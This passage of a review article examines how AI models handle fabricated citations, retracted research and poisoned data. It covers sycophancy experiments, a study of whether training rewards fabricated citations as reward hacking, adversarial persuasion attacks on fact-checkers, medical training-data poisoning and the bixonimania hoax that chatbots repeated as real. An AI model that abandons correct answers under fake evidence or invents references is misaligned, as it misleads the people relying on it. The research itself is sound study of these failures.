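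Fake citations could still be harmful despite the small rise, because the model was already following the user in 78.4% of replies by the third level, which left limited room for an increase. The citation was also added to a claim of expertise and a justification, and it might matter more as the user's only argument.

### A citation as the only argument

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) changes SycEval's script in two ways that would make the effect of a citation easier to isolate. The user names an answer at every level, and the levels no longer build on one another. At the citation level, the user attributes the answer to an invented author, title and journal and adds a two-sentence abstract, all written by GPT-5.5. The user claims no expertise and gives no separate justification.

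However, Yang and colleagues average their results over the four levels, so only about a quarter of the objections behind each figure cite a fake paper. They tested three small open models on 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. The table gives the share of correct answers each finished model gave up and the share of wrong answers it corrected.

| Model | Mathematics: gave up correct answer | Mathematics: corrected wrong answer | Medicine: gave up correct answer | Medicine: corrected wrong answer |
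|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 25.2% | 48.9% | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% | 37.8% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 24.6% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 84.5% |

On the medical questions, all three models gave up most of their correct answers. SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 changed their answers about as often when the user argued for a falsehood as when the user argued for a truth, so an onlooker could infer almost nothing about who was right from either model's change of answer.

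SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 did much better at mathematics, possibly because a model can redo a school sum but can't recheck a fact about a rare disease in the same way. If so, these models give way mainly when they can't check the answer. OLMo 3 doesn't fit this explanation, because on mathematics it was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Medical answers are also harder to grade, which could distort the comparison.

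### How much depends on the grader

Grading errors can change the results a great deal. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) reran SycEval's citation level on 400 questions with a much more capable model, GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-4o, the grader in the original experiment, counted 47 regressive and 46 progressive flips. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers and counted 19 regressive and 21 progressive. Only 29 replies counted as flips under both graders.

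The researchers also used their own grader, which reads the whole exchange instead of one answer at a time. Of the 40 replies that Gemini had counted as flips, this grader judged that 20 were not, and the researchers read those 20. In 11 of them, Luna had kept its correct answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because the wording or format had changed. Many of these replies pointed out that the citation was fabricated or that the user had misattributed a syndrome.

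In the other nine, Luna corrected a wrong answer. Pulipaka and colleagues treat these changes as proper responses to a valid challenge. That may be too generous, because the user also cited a fabricated paper to support the right answer. Luna may have reworked the problem and found its mistake, which would be a good reason to change its answer, or it may have relied on the fake paper and been right by luck.

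Without the 11 misgraded replies, Gemini's count would fall to 8 regressive flips in 400 exchanges, or 2%. The true figure is uncertain, because Pulipaka and colleagues also write that Luna gave up a correct answer in all 20 of the remaining flagged replies, which is more than Gemini's total of 19 regressive flips. Even GPT-4o's count of 47 would be about 12% of the exchanges, far below the rates for the small models. However, the scripts differ, and the small models' rates are shares of initially correct answers only.

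Counting flips also misses milder failures. In some replies, Luna reached the correct conclusion but flattered the user or accepted a false premise. Such a reply could lead a reader to trust the fake paper too much.

### Whether training rewards the look of a citation

A common explanation for sycophancy is preference training, a late stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers people prefer. If people prefer answers with references, a model could plausibly learn to treat references as a mark of truth, but the evidence for this is weak.

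Yang and colleagues tested their three models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already gave up 50.9% to 60.5% of their correct answers. Preference training lowered the rate by 5.4 points for SmolLM3 and 5.8 points for Tülu 3, and raised it by 3.3 points for OLMo 3. These averages don't suggest that preference training caused the problem, although a separate change at the citation level might not show up in them. Preference training could still have contributed indirectly, because other models that had gone through it wrote much of the material used in the earlier stages.

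Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked more directly at whether the appearance of a citation earns a reward. The study covers citations that models write, not ones that users give them. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in an answer that looks well sourced.

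Naboulsi trained a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers an evaluator would choose, using only surface features of citations. The preference model had no information about whether the cited works existed. It ranked answers from models that had been through the later stages of training above answers from base models, which had only learned to continue text, 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that the preference model was scoring answers higher for having more citations.

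This result shows what an evaluator would reward if it counted sources without checking them. Naboulsi deliberately withheld the information that would have let this evaluator do better, so the result does not show that AI companies' own preference models work this way.

Naboulsi also tested the effect of asking for citations, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine and 12 versions of open models at different stages of training. For models past the base stage, asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking these models for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. For base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, but these models seldom cited anything.

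The prediction that could best have supported reward hacking failed. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that later training would raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works, which a model is unlikely to remember. Fabrication rose steeply on those questions, from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it also rose on questions about well-known works. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is compatible with no difference. After Naboulsi added three more model versions, the estimated difference was slightly negative.

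Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the models may simply be following the instruction to provide citations. Even if training did reward fake references, it would take another experiment to show that this training also makes a model accept fake references from users, since a model might invent references and still question those it is given.

### When giving way is reasonable

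Scoring every flip as a failure assumes that the model should have ignored the citation. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish pressure, such as insistence or an appeal to status, from evidence, such as new facts, and argue that a model should resist pressure but change its position when the evidence warrants it. A fabricated citation looks like evidence, and a model without a search tool has few ways to tell that it is fake.

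Suppose such a model is 70% sure of its answer and the user's answer is the only alternative. Suppose also that users are six times as likely to produce a supporting paper when they are right as when they are wrong. The odds that the model is right then change from 7:3 to

7:3 × 1/6 = 7:18, and 7 / (7 + 18) = 28%.

The model should now switch to the user's answer. If its confidence had started at 99%, the same citation would lower it only to about 94%, and the model should keep its answer. The model would therefore be wrong to abandon its answer about vitamin C, though it might be reasonable to abandon a less certain one about a rare syndrome.

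In the experiments, the scripted user cites a paper against every answer, right or wrong. The citation is therefore no evidence that the answer is wrong (its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 6), but the model has no way to detect this. To separate poor judgement from reasonable deference, researchers could record the model's confidence in its answer before the objection. They could also compare its responses to fabricated and genuine citations for the same answer. If the responses were identical, the model would not be using what it has learned about the literature.

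A model cannot assume that an unfamiliar paper is fake, because it will not recall most obscure papers. Without a search tool, it should give its own answer, tell the user that it cannot confirm the paper exists, and explain how the finding, if genuine, would change that answer. This is more useful than agreeing or accusing the user of inventing the paper.

A model with search should look for the paper before it changes its answer, but database searches can be unreliable. When Naboulsi checked citations against several scholarly and legal databases, the results matched human judgements only 46% of the time in a hand-checked sample. The databases missed some real works, and finding a work does not establish that it supports the claim. Naboulsi therefore had a model with web search re-examine the citations that the databases had not confirmed. A real work with the wrong year or journal counted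 as genuine, but a real title listed with another work's authors counted as fabricated.

A fact-checker could apply the same rule to a user's citation. If the paper exists, the model should look for a retraction notice and read at least the abstract, because the user's summary may be false even when the title is real. It should then weigh the finding against the other evidence, which may well outweigh a single paper. If the model can't find the paper, it should say so and give the citation little or no weight. In the scurvy example, it would tell the user that it could not find Marlow's paper and that the answer is still vitamin C.

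## Experiments with false research in retrieved evidence and training data

If someone had really posted Marlow (2021) online, a fact-checker with a search tool might find it without a user citing it. The model would then treat the paper as evidence instead of as one side's argument in a dispute. Whether the search returns the paper depends first on how it ranks documents.

### How a search ranks documents

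Fact-checking systems commonly give each document a score for its relevance to the claim. An older scoring method, BM25, looks for shared words. Each word of the claim that also appears in a document adds to the document's score, and rare words add more. The weight of a word is roughly

ln(number of documents / number of documents containing the word).

In a collection of a million documents, "scurvy" might appear in 100 and get a weight of 9.2, while a word that appears in half the documents gets 0.7. BM25 also raises a document's score each time it repeats a search word, by less each time, and adjusts for the document's length.

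Many newer systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The system multiplies the claim's list by the document's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If the claim's embedding is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a document with the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94, and one with (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.40. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. This method can match "ascorbic acid" to "vitamin C", even though they share no words.

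Neither score depends on a study's size, which journal published it or whether the journal has retracted it. A paper written to show that vitamin D cures scurvy will mention vitamin D, scurvy and a cure, so it will score well on that claim even if its data are invented. A sound textbook chapter on vitamin C will probably score lower. A refutation would use much the same words as the false paper and score about as well, but an obscure false claim may have no refutation. An invented disease is the extreme case, because at first the only papers about it are fake.

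Web search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites, which can favour established sources. According to *HealthContradict* (2026), research on medical retrieval has focused on improving relevance, with only some attempts to consider the quality of the information.

### Which documents change an answer

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) investigated what leads a model to favour one document over another when search results disagree. The study tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and the researchers used Google to find real web pages on both sides. Each model then read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and had to answer from those paragraphs alone. A paragraph's win rate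 is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the paragraph's answer.

For every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question, as measured by embeddings. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

The researchers also edited the paragraphs arguing for "yes" and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective did no better than the control, and some stylistic edits did worse. But the win rate rose substantially when a paragraph opened by stating which question it was about, although this added no information about the answer.

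Relevance may therefore matter twice, first in getting a paper into the evidence and then in giving it more weight there. Neither fake nor genuine references gave a page any advantage, so these models were not using references to tell good evidence from bad.

Many of the questions have no settled answer, so the experiment measured how pages influenced a model's answers, not whether those answers were wrong. Wan and colleagues also left out each page's web address and publication date, so their results provide little evidence of how a model would react to the name of a respected journal. Later researchers tested this directly.

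### Changing the name of the source

Khan, Amani and colleagues made pairs of research articles with the same meaning but different journal or conference labels (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They then asked 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and several small open models, to choose between the articles in each pair.

An article labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. This is mostly sensible, because if two articles report the same thing, the one from a journal with expert reviewers in that field is more likely to be right. Some of the models' other choices are harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a machine translation conference, for papers on computational linguistics.

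Khan and colleagues also hid the sources' names and gave only a credential, such as a journal's H5-index. A journal has an H5-index of 50 if 50 of its articles from the past five years have at least 50 citations each. All the models favoured sources with higher values. This works if the figures are real, but predatory journals may forge theirs, and a model that cannot check may give a forged figure as much weight as a real one. The models also tended to treat similar-looking names as the same source, and Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this.

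The experiment did not include predatory journals because the researchers picked leading venues in each field. It also measured which article a model would select, whereas a fact-checker has to decide what is true.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) came closer to that decision in *Whose Facts Win?* by giving models two tables that contradicted each other. All the people, buildings and events in the tables were fictional, so a model could not know the answer from training. Suppose the tables give different opening dates for a museum, and a model assigns the earlier date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 60% when the earlier date comes from a government agency and the later one from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

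Across 7,440 pairs of tables, all 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers. Adding an academic title to a person's name had only a weak effect, perhaps because a title alone doesn't connect the person with the table's subject.

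For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, having a source mattered much more than having an official one. The model preferred a government agency to no source by 29.6 points but preferred it to a social media user by only 3.4.

When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, the repetition overrode the hierarchy, and every model switched to preferring that table over the government's. The preference moved by an average of 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Identical tables from two different users had a similar effect, at 34 points. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, however, the preference moved by only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models apparently responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

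This could favour retracted papers, since many copies of them stay online. If a search returned three copies of a retracted paper and one copy of its retraction notice, the model might favour the repeated text. Schuster and colleagues did not test this. Their tables held two equally plausible facts, and repetition might have less effect on a model with strong prior knowledge. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped but did not usually restore their original preferences.

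A model's answers about which sources it trusts don't reliably predict which ones it will rely on. Schuster and colleagues compared each model's choices in the tables with its answers when asked which of two sources was more credible. The two preferences were opposite in 38 of 195 comparisons. Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches, and Wan and colleagues found little connection between a paragraph's win rate and the model's own rating of how convincing it was. A model could therefore call a journal untrustworthy when asked and still rely on an article from it.

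### Adding a correction notice

A model can infer something about a paper from the journal's name before anyone has found a fault in the paper. A retraction notice is much stronger information, and the closest available test uses EU law instead of science. The EU sometimes publishes a corrigendum, a formal correction to a law it has already printed. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which version applied.

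| Information given with the two passages | Share of choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus each version's date and a label for the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without the labels, the models were close to guessing. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second, and they picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With the labels, these four were right at least 99% of the time, and Mistral 7B was right 65% of the time.

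This suggests that larger models will use a notice if they receive it, but can't tell from the wording alone which text is out of date. The labelled task was very easy, though, because the prompt also told the models that one version came from a corrigendum. Unlike a corrigendum, a retraction usually supplies no replacement text, so the model has to lower its confidence in a claim without an alternative to choose. Gracia's work is also a single-author preprint in which an AI model wrote the questions and a person reviewed only a few examples.

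A literature search found no controlled test that uses real retracted papers or papers from predatory journals as retrieved evidence. Such a test could give a model the same retracted paper with and without its retraction notice and compare the verdicts. For predatory journals, it could keep a paper's text the same and change only the journal's name. Until then, the effect of such papers on AI fact-checks can only be inferred from studies that used fictional tables, reputable journals and EU law.

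### Rewording the claim

A fact-check can also go wrong when all the documents are sound, because the wording of the claim affects both the search and the verdict. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*. They had a language model rewrite claims with 15 persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, and left the evidence unchanged.

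The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two public collections that pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS has longer claims and more evidence per claim. To measure verdict errors, the researchers skipped the search and gave the correct evidence to a classifier, a model trained to label claims as true or false. For comparison, they trained another classifier to judge claims without evidence.

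The table shows the rate of regressive flips on false claims for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

| Technique | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, correct evidence | FEVEROUS, no evidence | FEVEROUS, correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 35% | 7% | 40% | 4% |
| Appeal to popularity | 30% | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| Obfuscation | 73% | 38% | 65% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 | 31% | 7% | 32% | 4% |

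Appeals to authority were about as effective as the average technique, and correct evidence removed most of their effect. Obfuscation, which replaces specific details with vague ones, did far more damage. In one case, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months", which makes it harder to spot a contradiction with the evidence.

These figures cover only false claims that passed as true. When the classifier had the correct evidence, the opposite error was much more common. On average, rewording made it reject 39% of the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, and 45% of those in FEVEROUS. Some of these rejections may be partly justified. The researchers kept rewording techniques that preserved a claim's original verdict more than 80% of the time, so a minority of the reworded claims may have been too vague to judge.

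To measure retrieval errors, Leite and colleagues used each claim as a search query and counted how much of the correct evidence appeared in the top five results. With BM25, rewording lowered this share by 17 percentage points on average on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. With Contriever, which compares embeddings, it fell by 8 and 12 points.

Appeals to authority did relatively little harm here too, lowering BM25 by at most 14 points and Contriever by at most 7, averaged over the two collections. They probably leave most of the claim's names and dates in place for the search to match. Obfuscation, which removes those details, lowered BM25 by 54 points and Contriever by 44.

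An attacker who could try every technique on a claim and keep the most damaging version did much better than these averages. Against this attacker, RoBERTa's accuracy with the correct evidence fell from 94% to 16% on FEVER and from 89% to 25% on FEVEROUS. Two newer models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did similarly badly, but the researchers tested no frontier models.

These results suggest that good evidence is a fairly strong defence when a supposed expert supports a false claim, but only if the evidence is true. If the search returns a fabricated paper that agrees with the expert, a classifier that follows its evidence closely will reach the wrong verdict.

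### False text in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced a small part of it with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5, then trained models on the altered collection.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The researchers also trained some models with 4 billion parameters. They then prompted the models to write about the symptoms, risks and treatment of various conditions, and read hundreds of the passages to judge whether they could harm a patient.

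The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, even when false articles made up only 0.001% of the training text. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that at this level more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. It does not give the clean model's error rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. TechSpot also reports that the models trained on 0.5% or 1% false text produced more harmful statements about medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted.

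Standard benchmarks did not detect the damage. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on public tests of medical knowledge, which included questions from licensing and entrance exams. In these tests, a model chooses from a few fixed answers, while the harmful statements appeared in text that the models wrote freely. Models this small probably also score poorly on such exams even without poisoning, which leaves little room for a decline.

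### Papers in the training data before their retraction

The experiment showed that a small amount of false text can affect what a model writes without lowering its exam scores. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not absorbed claims from papers that journals retracted after it learned from them.

Alber and colleagues divided The Pile into sources that outsiders could easily fill with misinformation, such as general web pages, and sources they considered stable, including PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. That classification is reasonable if the threat is text that anyone can upload, but a paper-mill article in a PubMed journal has already passed the checks that justify calling PubMed stable. PubMed also supplied most of The Pile's mentions of the medical concepts in the study.

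The same gap affects the defence that Alber and colleagues propose. Their method compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of harmful content. But the relationships come from PubMed, so the method could confirm a false one that came from a retracted paper.

Retracted papers are present in training data. Gracia looked for 38,422 of them in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that developers use to train open models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200. Journals had retracted all of these before December 2022. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Among the papers with matching titles and years, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated review for 22%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. A notice can give several reasons, and many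 of the papers may have sound findings.

The 0.001% figure still doesn't apply directly to these papers. Alber and colleagues used thousands of articles that all contradicted accepted medicine on a few chosen subjects. Retracted papers are spread across many subjects, where sound papers usually outnumber them, and not all of them were written to mislead. The danger is probably greatest for a narrow claim that only a retracted paper and a few others discuss. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

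Gracia also tested whether uncorrected text in training data changes a model, and found no evidence that it does. The test compared a model trained on a legal collection containing the EU's errors with the general model it was built from. If the errors had affected the legal model, it should have assigned the erroneous passages a higher probability than the general model did. It rated the erroneous passage as more probable in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference small enough to be chance. Each error was only a few words in a very large collection, whereas Alber and colleagues repeated the same kind of falsehood many times.

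Deleting retracted papers from the training data would remove only some of their influence, because other authors keep using them. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Publishers' websites blocked many attempts to read those citations in context. Of the 24 that Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results.

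## The invented disease that chatbots reported as real

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested live chatbots by putting false research online and waiting for it to appear in their answers. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. The journal *Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026. The dates of the chatbots' first answers count against the interpretation that news sites soon gave the experiment, that chatbots trust whatever looks like a scientific paper.

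### The blog posts and the preprints

The team began in mid-March 2024 with posts on the blogging site Medium, one of which was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" Two preprints then went online on Preprints.org, a server supported by the publisher MDPI, on 26 April and 6 May.

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted the papers to look credible to a machine and to a careless human reader. Anyone who read them properly would have noticed the jokes. The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name she translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university does not exist. The name of the disease is also wrong, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions.

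The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that supposedly detects the disease with 92% accuracy. The next sentence calls this impressive, since "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some of them with skin types Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types runs only from I to VI. Both papers also define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

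A program that read only part of a paper could easily have missed the jokes. The first preprint's abstract contains no warning and states that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people. A system like FactArena, which keeps only the title and snippet of the top search result, would probably not retrieve the admission in the results section. The second preprint also lists three articles with "bixonimania" in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the team had posted anything about the disease. These would suggest an established field of research to a program that didn't look them up.

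### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises the chatbot answers that *Nature* collected. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Decisive Liberty's newsletter article *AI is a TOOL, NOT the Truth* dates both answers to 13 April 2024 and adds that Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Later that month, the search engine Perplexity gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease.

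Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, which implied that the disease exists. Others came from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She rejected these and said that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested several other conditions before bixonimania.

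Search engine ranking could explain the difference between the two kinds of question. Under BM25, a scoring method that gives more weight to rare words shared by the query and the document, a word found in only two of a million documents has a weight of ln(500,000), or about 13.1, compared with 9.2 for "scurvy" in the earlier example. A search for "bixonimania" would therefore have put the hoax at the top, with no genuine medical pages alongside it, whereas "pink eyelids" appears on many pages about real diseases. This is an inference, because the chatbots' search results from those conversations are not public.

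Using an invented word also limits how far the result applies. A false claim about aspartame or vaccines competes with a large amount of genuine research, both in search results and in a model's training data. Chatbots that repeat a claim about an invented word may still reject a false paper on a familiar subject.

Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine quote individual answers but don't report how many questions the team asked or how many times a chatbot doubted the disease. The answers show that chatbots presented the disease as real, but not how often they did so.

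Chatbots still disagreed about the disease two years later. In March 2026, Perplexity described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made-up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The outlet adds that AI platforms seem to have since recognized that the disease is invented.

In Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that current models give more accurate health information than earlier ones, and Google says that its reported answers came from older models. But a chatbot that searches for bixonimania today will also find news reports and an encyclopedia article that identify it as a hoax, so it can answer correctly without judging the papers. This can't fully explain the better answers, because ChatGPT gave a sceptical one before *Nature*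 published its report, but one such answer is little evidence of a general improvement. A better test would be to ask current models about a newly invented disease before anyone exposes the hoax.

### The figure of 40 million

Decisive Liberty's article opens with the claim that ChatGPT diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The figure actually comes from OpenAI's estimate, cited further down in the article, that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information every day.

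The headline of another article, *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, puts the number of people diagnosed in the thousands. The article correctly gives the 40 million as the number of people who use ChatGPT for health information. Nobody knows how many people received a diagnosis of bixonimania, but the number may be very small because the chatbots brought up the disease only after leading questions or when someone named it.

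### Whether the chatbots needed the papers

Qazinform says the chatbots treated the fake papers as reliable because they were formatted like professional medical research. In the article, Mahmud Omar, who led the study of discharge notes and Reddit posts described earlier, makes a similar point about medical writing in general. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it cannot explain the first answers if these dates are right.

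| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The team posts about bixonimania on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| Later in April 2024 | Perplexity gives a prevalence, and ChatGPT assesses users' symptoms |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
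| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes an article that mentions bixonimania |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

The server's record for Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) establishes when the first preprint was received and made public. Copilot and Gemini gave their answers two days before the server received it and 13 days before readers could see it. Decisive Liberty prints the date of 13 April but wrongly places the papers before the answers.

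The date of the Medium posts is also fairly certain. The first preprint cites one of them, labels it a "Fictional Reference" and gives its access date as 30 March 2024. A date in a hoax paper is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the other accounts. The 13 April date is harder to check because it comes from press reports of the answers. If it is correct, the blog posts were enough for Gemini to report the disease as real, and academic format played no part in its first answer.

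The answers' content also gives some indication of their source. Copilot's quoted remark contains nothing specific to the hoax, and a chatbot might call any unfamiliar medical-sounding word a rare condition. Gemini's answer mentions blue light, a detail that could hardly have come from the name alone, so it must have come from online material unless the question supplied it.

The prevalence Perplexity gave for bixonimania, one in 90,000, is too specific to be a guess. The same figure appears in the first preprint's abstract, so the preprint is a plausible source, but the Medium post about how many people suffer from bixonimania may have included it too. Even if Perplexity did take the figure from the preprint, it might have used any page that gave a number.

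To isolate the effect of academic format, the team would have needed several invented diseases. One could appear only in blog posts and another only in preprints, with the same claims and similar length. A third should appear nowhere online, to measure how often chatbots describe a disease only because they were asked about it. The team would then ask each chatbot the same questions many times. If chatbots described the preprint disease much more often than the blog disease, format would be the likely reason.

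Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that the chatbots picked up either source. She told Scientific American that she had expected the preprints to be filtered out and the blog posts to be too few to matter. She had planned the experiment to show students how text reaches a model through Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web pages that developers use as training data.

The speed of the first answers points to retrieval instead. They came about four weeks after the first posts, and developers usually need longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot and Perplexity also routinely searched the web. The hoax may have entered training data later, but the April 2024 answers are poor evidence that it did.

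### From a preprint to a journal

In November 2024, *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal owned by Springer Nature, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. In their discussion of screens, the researchers describe bixonimania as an "emerging" form of the condition linked to blue light and say research on the mechanism is under way.

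None of the measurements depend on that sentence, but the invented disease offered a convenient explanation for the association with screen time. The paper was evidently written without a careful reading of its source, and the reviewers and editors did not catch the mistake.

*Cureus* retracted the article 16 months later. According to Qazinform, the editors had discovered that it cited a fictional illness. The retraction came eight days before *Nature*'s report, although Decisive Liberty places it after the hoax became public. The second preprint had been online for almost two years when Preprints.org withdrew it on 10 April 2026 because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". Preprints.org has also taken down the first.

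A fact-checker should give the *Cureus* article no weight as evidence for bixonimania. The retraction is a reason to treat the data on the 250 patients with more caution, but it doesn't show that the data are false.

Medical journals have also published invented cases and diseases that were not tests of chatbots. Retraction Watch (2025) describes a retracted case report of "Tin Man syndrome", about a patient with a displaced heart. Co-author Basalilah admitted that the case was not real but claimed that someone had faked it to damage the authors' reputation. The journal also retracted five of his other case studies, which he continues to defend. For April Fool's Day in 2006, the *BMJ* described an invented disease called "motivational deficiency disorder", a supposedly medical form of extreme laziness, as part of a campaign against the marketing of illness.

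Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots more likely to accept bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it, but she gives no measurements. If she is right, false research passed from the web to a journal and back to AI systems. Comparing chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after 27 November 2024 would help test her claim. Perplexity's later description of an "emerging" disease echoes the *Cureus* sentence, but both preprints also describe bixonimania as having "emerged" as a subject of study, so the word doesn't identify the source.

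There is also no proof that Banchhor and colleagues got the reference from a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly take references from AI tools without reading the cited papers. Banchhor and colleagues may have done so, or they may have found the preprint through an ordinary search.

### Invented references in published papers

Computer science provides better evidence that AI-generated errors are reaching the literature. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in eight AI and computer security venues. The team's software searched scholarly databases and the web for each cited title and flagged 2,530 citations it could not match. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid.

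Only about 1 in 3,000 citations is invalid, but 604 papers (1.07%) contain at least one. That share rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025, an increase of 80.9%. The 2020–2024 figure shows that AI is not the only cause, as authors have long copied references from one another and introduced errors. The rise in 2025 is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

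When researchers had 13 language models generate 375,440 citations across 40 areas of computer science, between 14.23% and 94.93% were fabricated, depending on the model. The rate in published papers is much lower, so authors must be removing nearly all of these fabricated citations before publication or never using them.

The checks that should catch the rest seem weak. Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the respondents, 87.2% reported using AI tools in their work. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people may understate their own carelessness.

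Once a few real papers have copied an invented reference, a search for it returns their bibliographies, which a fact-checker could mistake for confirmation. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found errors spreading from one paper to another. They also warn that future models could learn invented references from published papers and repeat them, but they did not test this.

Their count also leaves out errors like the one *Cureus* published. The software checks whether a work with the cited title exists. The bixonimania preprints did exist, so it would have counted a citation to either one as valid.

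## Tests of whether AI systems recognise retracted papers

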